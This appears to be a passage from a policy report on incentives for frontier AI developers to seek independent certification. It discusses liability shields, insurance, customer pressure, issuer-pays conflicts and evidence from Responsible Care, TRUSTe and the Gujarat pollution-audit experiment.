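Connecticut enacted a more definite but still limited benefit in spring 2026, as part of a broad AI law. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) sets up a trial of independent verification that is due to run from July 2027 to June 2030. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations to verify AI models. Each organisation must propose an acceptable level of risk, a way to measure it and a target that a model must reach. It must also have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change.

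According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026), the bill as the state senate amended it would let a developer present verification as evidence when a private party sued over personal injury or property damage. The case would have to concern a risk that the state had approved the verifier to assess, so verification against cyberattacks, for example, would not help in a case about dangerous medical advice. The developer could not use the evidence if it had acted recklessly or wilfully, materially misled the verifier, or failed to make a correction that the verifier required.

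This is more useful to a developer than California's clause because the developer can offer evidence that its model passed or that it is in good standing, not merely that an audit took place. The last exception also gives a developer a reason to fix what the verifier finds. But the court need not presume anything in the developer's favour, and the evidence is inadmissible in enforcement cases that the attorney general or a state agency brings. The verifier must also share data with the attorney general and report to that office every year. A cautious company might hesitate to join a scheme that gives information to an official who could sue it, when it could not use its verification as evidence in that lawsuit.

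An earlier draft of Connecticut's bill included a stronger measure, a safe harbour programme that would have given AI users certain protections under the state's data privacy and unfair trade practices laws (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The senate removed the programme in the same amendment that added the pilot.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* contrasts Connecticut's pilot with SB 813, which it says failed. The bill became law, but without the shield the essay describes. Neither state has yet offered developers the exchange Ball proposed, and whether it would attract them is untested. If few developers seek verification in California or Connecticut, we will learn little about whether a strong shield would work.

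### Would developers take less care?

The most obvious drawback of a shield is that it weakens the threat that makes firms careful. Suppose the developer in the example could spend $5 million on a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion award from 2% to 1.5%. The safeguard lowers its expected cost by $10 million, so the developer buys it. With a shield that removes 75% of the cost, the safeguard saves only $2.5 million, and the developer no longer has a financial reason to buy it.

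Supporters can reply that the certifier would require the safeguard, so the public would get it without waiting for an accident and a lawsuit. Ball's exceptions would also still allow lawsuits over the worst conduct. But the certifier would have to know which safeguards are worth requiring. Developers usually know more about their own models, and liability gives them a reason to adopt a useful precaution even if no standard mentions it. A shield weakens that reason, which would do the most harm in a field where standards are new and likely to miss useful precautions.

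Ball doubts that lawsuits deter very well, since very few cases reach trial and awards for similar harms vary widely. The variation in awards gives this view some support. The rarity of trials is weaker evidence, because companies also pay to settle cases and have reason to avoid the conduct that leads to them.

A weaker shield would preserve more deterrence but attract fewer firms. If the shield in the example removed only a quarter of the expected cost, the safeguard would still save the developer $7.5 million and be worth buying. But the shield would be worth only $10 million, half the cost of certifying even with the short delay.

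### Certificates as cover

AI Frontiers also raises the problem that developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Legal protection could make this worse. Buyers eventually stop trusting a lax certificate, but protection written into law lasts until a court or an official intervenes. Careless developers may also want that protection more than careful ones, because they expect more lawsuits.

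Legislators can respond by discouraging leniency. Under the May 2025 version of SB 813, the attorney general could have revoked a certifier's status if a model it had certified caused significant harm. Connecticut can withdraw a verifier's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm that verification was meant to prevent and the cause was a material flaw in the verifier's methods. California's final law lets IVOs accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess but forbids fees that depend on the result. A certifier could still write a favorable report in the hope of repeat business.

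AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged how safe a developer was would lose its own money, whereas a certifier might lose only its reputation or licence.

A very strong shield creates the opposite danger. Every sensible developer would then need a certificate, and private certifiers would in effect be regulators. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* cautiously supported the 2025 version of the bill but warned about this danger. It pointed to the body that oversees American stockbrokers, which grew out of voluntary associations and now has a central regulatory role.

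### When an audit helps the other side

In American lawsuits, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. A strict audit creates many such documents, including lists of faults, internal emails about those faults and estimates of repair costs. If a developer leaves a fault unrepaired and someone is later hurt, these documents may show that the developer knew about the danger. Without the audit, the developer might have been able to say it didn't know.

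This could cancel out a weak shield. Suppose that audit papers raise the yearly chance of the $2 billion award from 2% to 2.5%, adding $10 million to the expected cost. If an evidence clause removes 10% of the new $50 million total, the developer still expects to pay $45 million, which is $5 million more than without an audit. A 75% shield would reduce the total to $12.5 million. Strict audits are the most likely to uncover faults, so firms that choose a demanding certifier most need a strong shield.

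One reply is that large developers already test their own models and keep records that a plaintiff could demand, so an audit adds less risk for them than for a firm that had done no testing. A developer that promptly repairs what an auditor finds may also look better in court for having sought the audit. Legislators could keep audit papers out of lawsuits, but injured people would then lose some of the best evidence of what went wrong. SB 813 lets IVOs redact trade secrets and security details from what they file with the state, but it has no rule that keeps audit papers from plaintiffs.

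### Harms larger than a firm's assets

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem, in which someone who could not pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it or insure against it.

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. It would refuse to spend $100 million a year on a safeguard that removed the danger, although the safeguard would prevent $500 million a year in expected harm.

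A shield is also worth less to the developer than the size of the harm suggests. A defence that defeated three quarters of such claims would save it $37.5 million a year, not $375 million. A rule that cut every award by three quarters would save it nothing, because the remaining $125 billion would still bankrupt it. Developers would therefore most value protection from lawsuits they could survive, which excludes those over the worst AI disasters. A shield against claims over such disasters would remove little deterrence, since most of it was already missing, but victims would lose their claim to whatever the company had left.

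Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, because it makes more money available to pay damages and gives the insurer a reason to check on the developer. But few insurers could cover a $500 billion loss. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers as already pulling back from AI risks.

Another approach is to offer developers protection from ordinary lawsuits in return for scrutiny of extraordinary risks. The May 2025 version of SB 813 required certifiers to say how they would deal with cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and models that escape human control, while its protection for developers applied to injury and property claims of any size. A developer might accept close examination of its defences against a catastrophe to be safer from the lawsuits it expects. This works only if the ordinary lawsuits are a large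 enough threat, and the protection strong enough, to justify the whole examination.

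## The view that buyers, insurers and threatened rules drive certification

On the outside-pressure view, a firm certifies because a customer, an insurer or a threatened law has made refusing worse for it than certifying. Firms should therefore certify when somebody starts to insist on it, and mediocre firms may give in sooner than good ones because they have more to fear. If firms instead certify to signal that they are better than their rivals, those that certify should tend to be the best ones, and they should lose interest once weaker rivals hold the same certificate.

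### When a large customer insists

A carmaker buys parts from many factories, and inspecting the environmental practices of each would be expensive. If it requires a certificate, the suppliers pay for the inspections and the carmaker only has to check that each certificate is valid. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash 2005) notes that Ford required its suppliers to certify to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard discussed earlier. It cites an estimate that setting up the management system and hiring an outside auditor initially cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per factory. A factory that earned $500,000 a year in profit from its sales to Ford would probably have paid this even if no other customer cared about certification.

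The threat works only if the customer can carry it out without serious harm to itself. Ford could replace most suppliers. But while no frontier developer has a certificate, a business that refused to use uncertified frontier models would have to use a weaker model or none. Once one leading developer certified, the business could insist on a certificate and still get a good model. The first developer to certify could therefore expose the others to customer pressure that none of them faces now.

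Customers also insist on the protections that matter to them. Corporate software buyers often ask for a SOC 2 report on a supplier's security controls, since a breach could expose their own data. Government buyers are more likely to care about protecting people outside the transaction, because governments have to deal with the consequences for everyone.

### Certification as a club

Potoski and Prakash treat ISO 14001 as a club. Economists call something a club good if members can share it without using it up and the club can withhold it from everyone else, as with an uncrowded private swimming pool. The good that ISO 14001 members share is the programme's reputation. A factory can cut its pollution without joining, but it can advertise its membership only if it is certified. One manager told Potoski and Prakash that the factory flew an ISO 14001 flag. The main burden of membership is following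 the rules, since the fees are small by comparison.

The people who might reward members include customers, shareholders, neighbours, environmental groups and regulators. All nine state and federal regulators Potoski and Prakash interviewed saw the certificate as a sign of some commitment, though one said very few regulators would give a certified factory an automatic pass. A government-run club can offer benefits that a private club has no power to grant. Coglianese and Nash describe an American one, Performance Track, which gave members low priority for routine inspections and lighter reporting duties.

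Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air rules to find out which ones became certified and whether it helped. Only 151 (4%) had done so by the end of 2001. The researchers first estimated each facility's chance of becoming certified, mostly from its record in 1995 and 1996. They then compared how much time certified and uncertified facilities spent in breach of the rules during 2000 and 2001.

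Facilities that regulators inspected more often were more likely to certify, with the predicted chance rising from 1.9% for a facility with few inspections to 2.6% for one with many. Facilities were also more likely to certify if their state had stricter rules on hazardous air pollutants or their neighbours were better educated. These results support the pressure view, although even heavily inspected facilities rarely certified.

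The compliance records are harder to reconcile with signalling. Facilities that had been in breach about half the time had a 1.8% chance of joining, compared with about 1% for those that had always complied and those that never had. If facilities certified to show their good records, those with perfect records should have been the most likely to join. Facilities with perfect records may have felt that regulators already trusted them, whereas those with middling records had a reputation to repair.

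State laws that protected the findings of environmental audits had no detectable effect on whether firms became certified. This is weak evidence against the idea that firms avoid certification because they fear audit records could be used against them. But the federal regulator opposed these protections, so managers may not have relied on them.

Potoski and Prakash estimate that certification cut the time a facility spent in breach by about 25 days a year. Before adjustment, certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and the rest 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. The larger estimate depends on adjusting for which facilities chose to certify, which includes assuming that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by affecting whether it certifies. Prakash and Potoski's later book (2006) also finds that certified facilities comply better and, on average, pollute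 less. These findings may be compatible with those of King and colleagues, who found that the certificate added little to what an uncertified management system achieved. Potoski and Prakash had no direct data on which facilities already had such a system, so some of the benefit they attribute to certification may come from the system itself.

### When an insurer refuses or reprices cover

An insurer has its own money at stake, so it may charge certified firms less or refuse to cover uncertified ones. If a developer would pay $10 million a year for insurance without a certificate and $6 million with one, a certificate that costs $3 million a year would save it $1 million a year overall. Refusal puts more pressure on a start-up whose customers demand proof of insurance than on a large developer that can pay ordinary claims from its own funds.

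An insurer that refuses to cover AI at all, however careful the client, creates no pressure to certify. Most of the change in American business insurance during 2026 was of this kind. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that ordinary policies used to cover losses involving AI because they didn't exclude them, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording behind most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower versions and quotes a lawyer who has seen a growing number of insurers file with state regulators to use them.

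*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through professional liability policies too. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the market is split and that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI.

Insurers are cautious partly because AI can turn one mistake into many claims. In Lyons's example, a badly adjusted AI inspection system passes an entire defective production run, and thousands of customers claim at once. A flaw in a frontier model could be worse for insurers, since thousands of businesses may use the same model. Insurers also have little loss history to use in setting prices. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study that found 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, hardly any involving businesses that merely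 use AI.

Some companies are trying to fill the gap left by AI exclusions. Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's AI agents, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. But demand may still be low. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, told Hinton that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies.

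### AIUC-1 and its reach

The clearest link between AI insurance and certification is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). In October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint certification, which they presented as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The certification combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

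The partnership could matter more than the insurance at first. Many software suppliers already need a SOC 2 report to satisfy customers, who could make a similar demand for AI agents. Accountants are preparing to do these assessments. In November Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, announced that it had become a fully accredited AIUC-1 assessor. Two weeks later the financial software company BlackLine announced that it had earned the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

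BlackLine's customers can learn something from this certificate about the agents that handle their accounts, but as with other product certificates, they learn little about the developer of the underlying model. The insurance exclusions may leave a developer to pay more of its own losses, but they don't require it to take any precaution.

Insurers could push developers to address catastrophic risks by covering those risks only for developers that pass a strict audit. A group of insurers might be able to share a loss of $1 billion, but not the $500 billion loss in the earlier example. The judgment-proof problem also gives developers little reason to buy such cover unless a law or a customer requires it. Neither AIUC-1 nor Harbor's product is designed for disasters on that scale, so for now insurance does little to push frontier developers to seek certification covering their most dangerous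 risks.

### Certifying to head off a law

Firms can sometimes prevent regulation by giving the public part of what a law would have provided. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this as a way to keep people from campaigning for a law. Organising a campaign takes time and money, so people do it only if they expect to gain enough.

Suppose a strict safety law would be worth 100 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 30. If firms do nothing, the public campaigns and gains 70 overall. If firms voluntarily adopt measures worth 75, the law would add only 25, which is less than the cost of the campaign. The public then has no reason to campaign, and both sides can be better off because the public gets 75 instead of 70 and the firms avoid the law.

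The better organised a law's supporters are, the more firms have to do voluntarily to prevent a campaign for it. If campaigning cost 60, firms could prevent the campaign with measures worth only 45.

Maxwell and colleagues tested this idea with data on releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in the membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that a greater threat led firms to release less. This is better evidence of real effort than a count of certificates, since a firm can hold a certificate without polluting less. But conservation groups can also organise boycotts and protests, so some of the effect may come from pressure other than the threat of a law. The results also do not show that firms would pay an outsider to examine them.

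Outside examination helps if legislators don't trust what firms say about themselves. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, argues that an industry may forestall regulation by showing legislators that it can police its own members. Each firm is then tempted to leave the work to others, because it would avoid regulation even if it did nothing. The American chemical industry's association dealt with this by requiring members to join its Responsible Care programme and threatening to expel those that consistently fell short. But the programme did not appear to reduce members' pollution, according to an earlier study by King and Lenox that Potoski and Prakash cite.

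There are only a few frontier developers, so they could agree on a common audit more easily than hundreds of chemical companies could. But if one developer refused the audit or had a serious accident, legislators could conclude that the voluntary approach had failed.

A voluntary programme can also mean that the threat of regulation is weak. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers agreements in which a government offers firms some technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. Governments may use these agreements when political opposition has made a tax impossible, and firms then have little to fear from doing the minimum. The White House accord of September 2026 could be either a concession made under threat of regulation or a substitute for rules that could not pass. Its loose terms on who may assess developers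 fit the second reading somewhat better.

### Regulatory markets

Under Hadfield's proposal for regulatory markets, governments would require companies to buy oversight from private regulators and would decide which regulators may sell it. Hadfield and Clark develop the idea for AI, first in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and then in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would regulate.

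They think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI quickly enough, and that industry lacks the democratic authority to decide which risks the public should bear. They propose that a government set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and that private regulators work out how to achieve it and apply for licences. Companies must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which and can switch. The government keeps checking results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

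The private regulators compete on cost and efficiency, which is supposed to make oversight cheaper and more inventive. The government holds them all to the same outcome so that competition doesn't make oversight laxer. Hadfield and Clark add that the threat of losing a licence must be believable. A government that licensed only one or two regulators could hardly close one, so they suggest it might have to limit each regulator's market share.

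Their example for frontier models is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The government would announce a date from which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would judge applicants against the general principle that their work should justify high confidence that attackers couldn't use the model to help make biological weapons. The experts would refine the requirement as they learned more.

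Oversight is much harder to judge in this example than with self-driving cars. A government can count car accidents every month and see which private regulator's clients have too many. Biological attacks are so rare that a government would learn almost nothing about the quality of the testing from years without one. Oversight then depends on whether the experts can tell thorough red-teaming from superficial red-teaming. If they can't, developers can save money by hiring the superficial testers, and competition will make oversight worse.

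### The mandates in view

Illinois already has a law, SB 315, that requires annual independent audits and sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026). The audit requirement applies to large frontier developers from 2028 and is the first of its kind in an American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Virginia has so far only told a legislative commission to study how the state could license IVOs.

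Three major proposals in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit |
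| FRONTIER Act | Bill, not enacted | Annual audit, plus a licensed IVO for the largest developers |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal, not enacted | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, comes closest to a regulatory market. A large developer would have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it was following its own safety framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and practices were good enough. The IVO's examination would be much more demanding, because a developer can easily comply with a weak framework.

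Under the July text, the IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad one from the government. The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless the IVO had identified the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. A developer that broke these rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

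The bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, whereas Ball's shield would have protected the developer. This protection might persuade more organisations to take on the work, but the government would then have to rely mainly on the licence to keep them careful.

Supporters didn't expect the bill to pass easily. In *What They're Saying* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it the best AI safety bill ever introduced but describes passing such legislation as "a pretty heavy lift". The sponsors narrowed the bill's preemption of state law after feedback on an earlier draft, according to Trahan's office. One supporter, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, still wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Developers therefore can't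 be sure whether the Illinois audits would survive the bill.

The other two proposals would give the government a larger role in examining developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before a model is released. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. A developer worried about either bill might support private certification as an alternative.

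### Why firms might certify early or wait

An early voluntary audit could reveal a developer's worst faults while there is still time to fix them in private. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each IVO report within 30 days. Qualified auditors may also be scarce when mandates take effect, and a developer that already works with one would be less likely to have to wait. Early participants can influence the standards too, because regulators are likely to borrow from methods that auditors have already tried.

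Waiting makes sense if early work might not count toward a later legal requirement. Leaving out repeat fees, suppose that certification costs $20 million now, that a law will require it in two years, and that it brings the developer $8 million a year until then.

| | Cost now | Cost when the law starts | Benefit before then | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Certify early, and none of the work counts later | 20 | 20 | 16 | 24 |
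| Certify early, and three quarters of the work counts later | 20 | 5 | 16 | 9 |

Certifying early costs the developer an extra $4 million if the law adopts a different standard or the chosen certifier doesn't get a licence. If most of the work carries over, certifying early saves $11 million. Legislators could therefore encourage it by announcing which existing audits will count. A developer that expects the MONITOR Act or a similar law has less reason to certify early, because a private certificate might not satisfy a government examiner.

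A mandate also removes most of the value of standing out through certification, since every developer would have to undergo the audit. Developers that certified early would stand out only until the law took effect, and they might have delayed their models to get certified while rivals kept releasing theirs.

A developer that passes a strict audit shows legislators that such audits are practical, which may make a mandate more likely. A careless developer would see this as a reason to refuse the audit, but a careful one might welcome a mandate because it would force rivals to pay for repairs that the careful developer had already made.

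## The view that firms choose weak certifiers unless strictness is imposed

Sceptics argue that a firm free to choose its own certifier will usually choose a lenient one. A customer may insist on a certificate, but if several certifiers offer it, the firm has reason to look for one that charges little, asks few questions and rarely refuses. Certifiers know this and compete for the firm's business. On this view, voluntary certification is unlikely to be strict, and strictness requires someone other than the firm to choose the certifier, pay it or check its work.

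### How payment affects the verdict

In the issuer-pays model, a firm chooses and pays the organization that evaluates it. The name comes from credit ratings, where a company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. Financial audits and most certifications work in much the same way.

A certifier may pass firms that should fail even if nobody offers it a bribe. Suppose it would earn $1 million from keeping a client, but finds a fault that should make the client fail. If it fails the client, the client can go elsewhere next year, and other firms may hear that this certifier is difficult. If it overlooks the fault, it keeps the client and may attract others with faults of their own. A certifier that intends to pass everyone also has little reason to run expensive tests, so it can charge less than an honest competitor.

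The risk of exposure gives certifiers a reason to be strict. If there is a 5% chance that the overlooked fault comes to light, and this would cost the certifier $10 million in lost business, the expected cost is $500,000 and the certifier still profits from overlooking the fault. At a 20% chance, the expected cost is $2 million and the certifier does better by being honest. We should therefore expect certifiers to be most lenient where failures are rare or hard to trace to a bad examination, and catastrophic failures of AI models are likely to be rare.

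Credit ratings offer some evidence for this view. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Critics have blamed similar conflicts of interest for certified breast implants that contained industrial silicone, ordinary grain sold as organic, and security reports based on little testing.

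Firms do sometimes set up strict inspection for themselves. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865. The association became the first TÜV, one of a group of inspection bodies that now check products such as cars and medical devices. But a brewer could lose his brewery if his boiler exploded, so he gained nothing from an inspector who passed an unsafe one. The sceptics' argument is stronger where most of the danger falls on other people.

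### Shopping among certifiers

*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) studies the owner of a product who can choose among certifiers, some more sympathetic to owners than others. Buyers know how sympathetic each certifier is. The owner does best by choosing the most lenient certifier whose approval will still persuade buyers.

Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and buyers want an expected quality of at least 60. A certifier that passes everything above 20 is strict enough, because the products it passes have an average quality of 60. A stricter certifier would only increase the firm's chance of failing. If buyers wanted an expected quality of 80, however, the firm would need a certifier with a pass mark of 60. Demanding buyers can therefore get strict certification without a mandate, and a firm that buyers distrust needs a stricter certifier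 than one they trust.

Lerner and Tirole assume that buyers know which certifiers are strict. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, assume instead that some investors take ratings at face value. An agency then inflates its ratings whenever the extra fees outweigh the expected damage to its reputation. They predict more inflated ratings in booms, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely to expose a bad rating. Most customers of AI companies have probably never heard of the organisations that assess AI models, so they may resemble these trusting investors more than Lerner and Tirole's informed buyers.

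Competition can make ratings worse in this model, because an issuer can approach several agencies and buy only the most favourable rating. This can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose each certifier wrongly passes an unsafe firm 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. An unsafe firm that tries three certifiers and publishes only the best result has a 49% chance of a pass.

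Two remedies are to make firms pay before they know the result and to publish every result. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required upfront payment. This stops a firm from withholding the fee after a bad rating, but the agency may still hope for repeat business.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's association created its Responsible Care programme in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. The association had not expelled any member for falling short when King and Lenox published their study of the programme, *Industry Self-Regulation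 Without Sanctions*, in 2000.

King and Lenox used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others in its line of business, adjusting for size. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known companies.

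Members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their peers, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore better evidence that membership didn't help than that it did harm. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully report progress while improving no faster than non-members. Members may also have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more fully.

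King and Lenox say membership may be a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. They contrast it with the American nuclear industry's own safety institute, which was backed by a government regulator. The institute twice gave its assessments to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need informed outsiders who can impose penalties.

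Responsible Care had no outside certifier at the time, so the study can't show whether companies pick lenient ones. But the programme made outside certification compulsory for members from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at members' and non-members' plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

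Lenient certifiers could explain these results, but so could the content of the standard. By 2002 the programme had replaced its old codes with a "modernized management system", according to a representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A certifier could examine a plant's management system thoroughly and still have no reason to object to how much the plant polluted.

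### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe was an outside judge, and websites paid it to certify them. Edelman's study, mentioned earlier, matched TRUSTe's list of certified sites against safety ratings for about half a million popular websites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, which ran automated tests for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. It rated 5.4% of the certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

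Most certified sites were therefore fine, and the study doesn't suggest that the seal made any site worse. Edelman also examined a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had somewhat stricter requirements, and found that its holders were slightly more trustworthy than average, so a paid certifier can evidently be useful. But the market didn't drive out the laxer seal, which was the better known of the two.

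TRUSTe's later record fits the idea that a certifier saves money by checking less. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised. TRUSTe settled the case.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 it has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, based on pollution measurements an auditor takes over three visits. As safeguards, the rules limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years running, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would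 have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on about half of 473 plants over two years. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Near the end of that year, engineers also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system.

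The table shows the share of readings for particulates (soot and dust in the air) that fell just within the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| System | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Assigned auditor, pooled pay and re-checks | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from hiring better auditors.

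Plants under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator punished them most. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times that. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

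The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that each reform depended on the others. Without re-checks, auditors could collect the higher fee without reporting more accurately, and auditors known for leniency would still get more work if they weren't assigned at random.

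Evidence from Gujarat supports the sceptics' diagnosis, since limits on workload, compulsory rotation and the threat of losing a licence had not kept auditors honest. But it also shows that many of the same auditors could do better under different rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator issued guidelines in 2015 requiring random assignment, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that it also adopted a predetermined fee.

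### Would this work if audits were voluntary?

Gujarat's audits were compulsory, and a plant that didn't submit one risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the study submitted no report in a typical year, and the new system didn't noticeably change that share. Under a voluntary scheme with equally honest auditors, a dirty plant could avoid the audit without breaking the law.

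The dirtiest plants, which made nearly all the pollution cuts in Gujarat, would have the most reason to decline voluntary certification. A voluntary scheme might therefore give buyers reliable certificates for clean plants but do little to reduce pollution. It could cut pollution more if buyers shunned plants without a certificate, but buyers would then be compelling plants to take part, as the law did in Gujarat.

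Re-checking would also be harder for AI. If two engineers measure the same chimney with the same equipment, a large difference between their readings suggests that one of them is wrong. A second assessor could also repeat a test on the same version of a model and catch an auditor who had never run it. But if the test itself was poor, both could honestly report the same misleading result. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

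Random assignment also has a drawback, since each new assessor must spend time learning how a lab works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years where this learning takes a long time. They also note that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, which might help in a field with few AI assessors. But they don't think this is enough, because recent American history suggests that reporting can be unreliable even in very concentrated markets if they lack oversight.

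### When AI labs hire their own referees

The objection in AI Frontiers that developers would choose and pay their own IVOs applies to the FRONTIER Act as well as to voluntary schemes. The worry is reasonable, since audits in Gujarat were compulsory but still not strict.

Fathom replies that the government would set the safety standards, so the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be separate. This would stop a lab from shopping for a weaker standard. But the plant, the auditor and the regulator were also separate in Gujarat, and auditors still reported false readings. Fathom's argument therefore depends on the government checking the verifiers' work closely. The FRONTIER Act's reporting and licensing rules partly provide for this.

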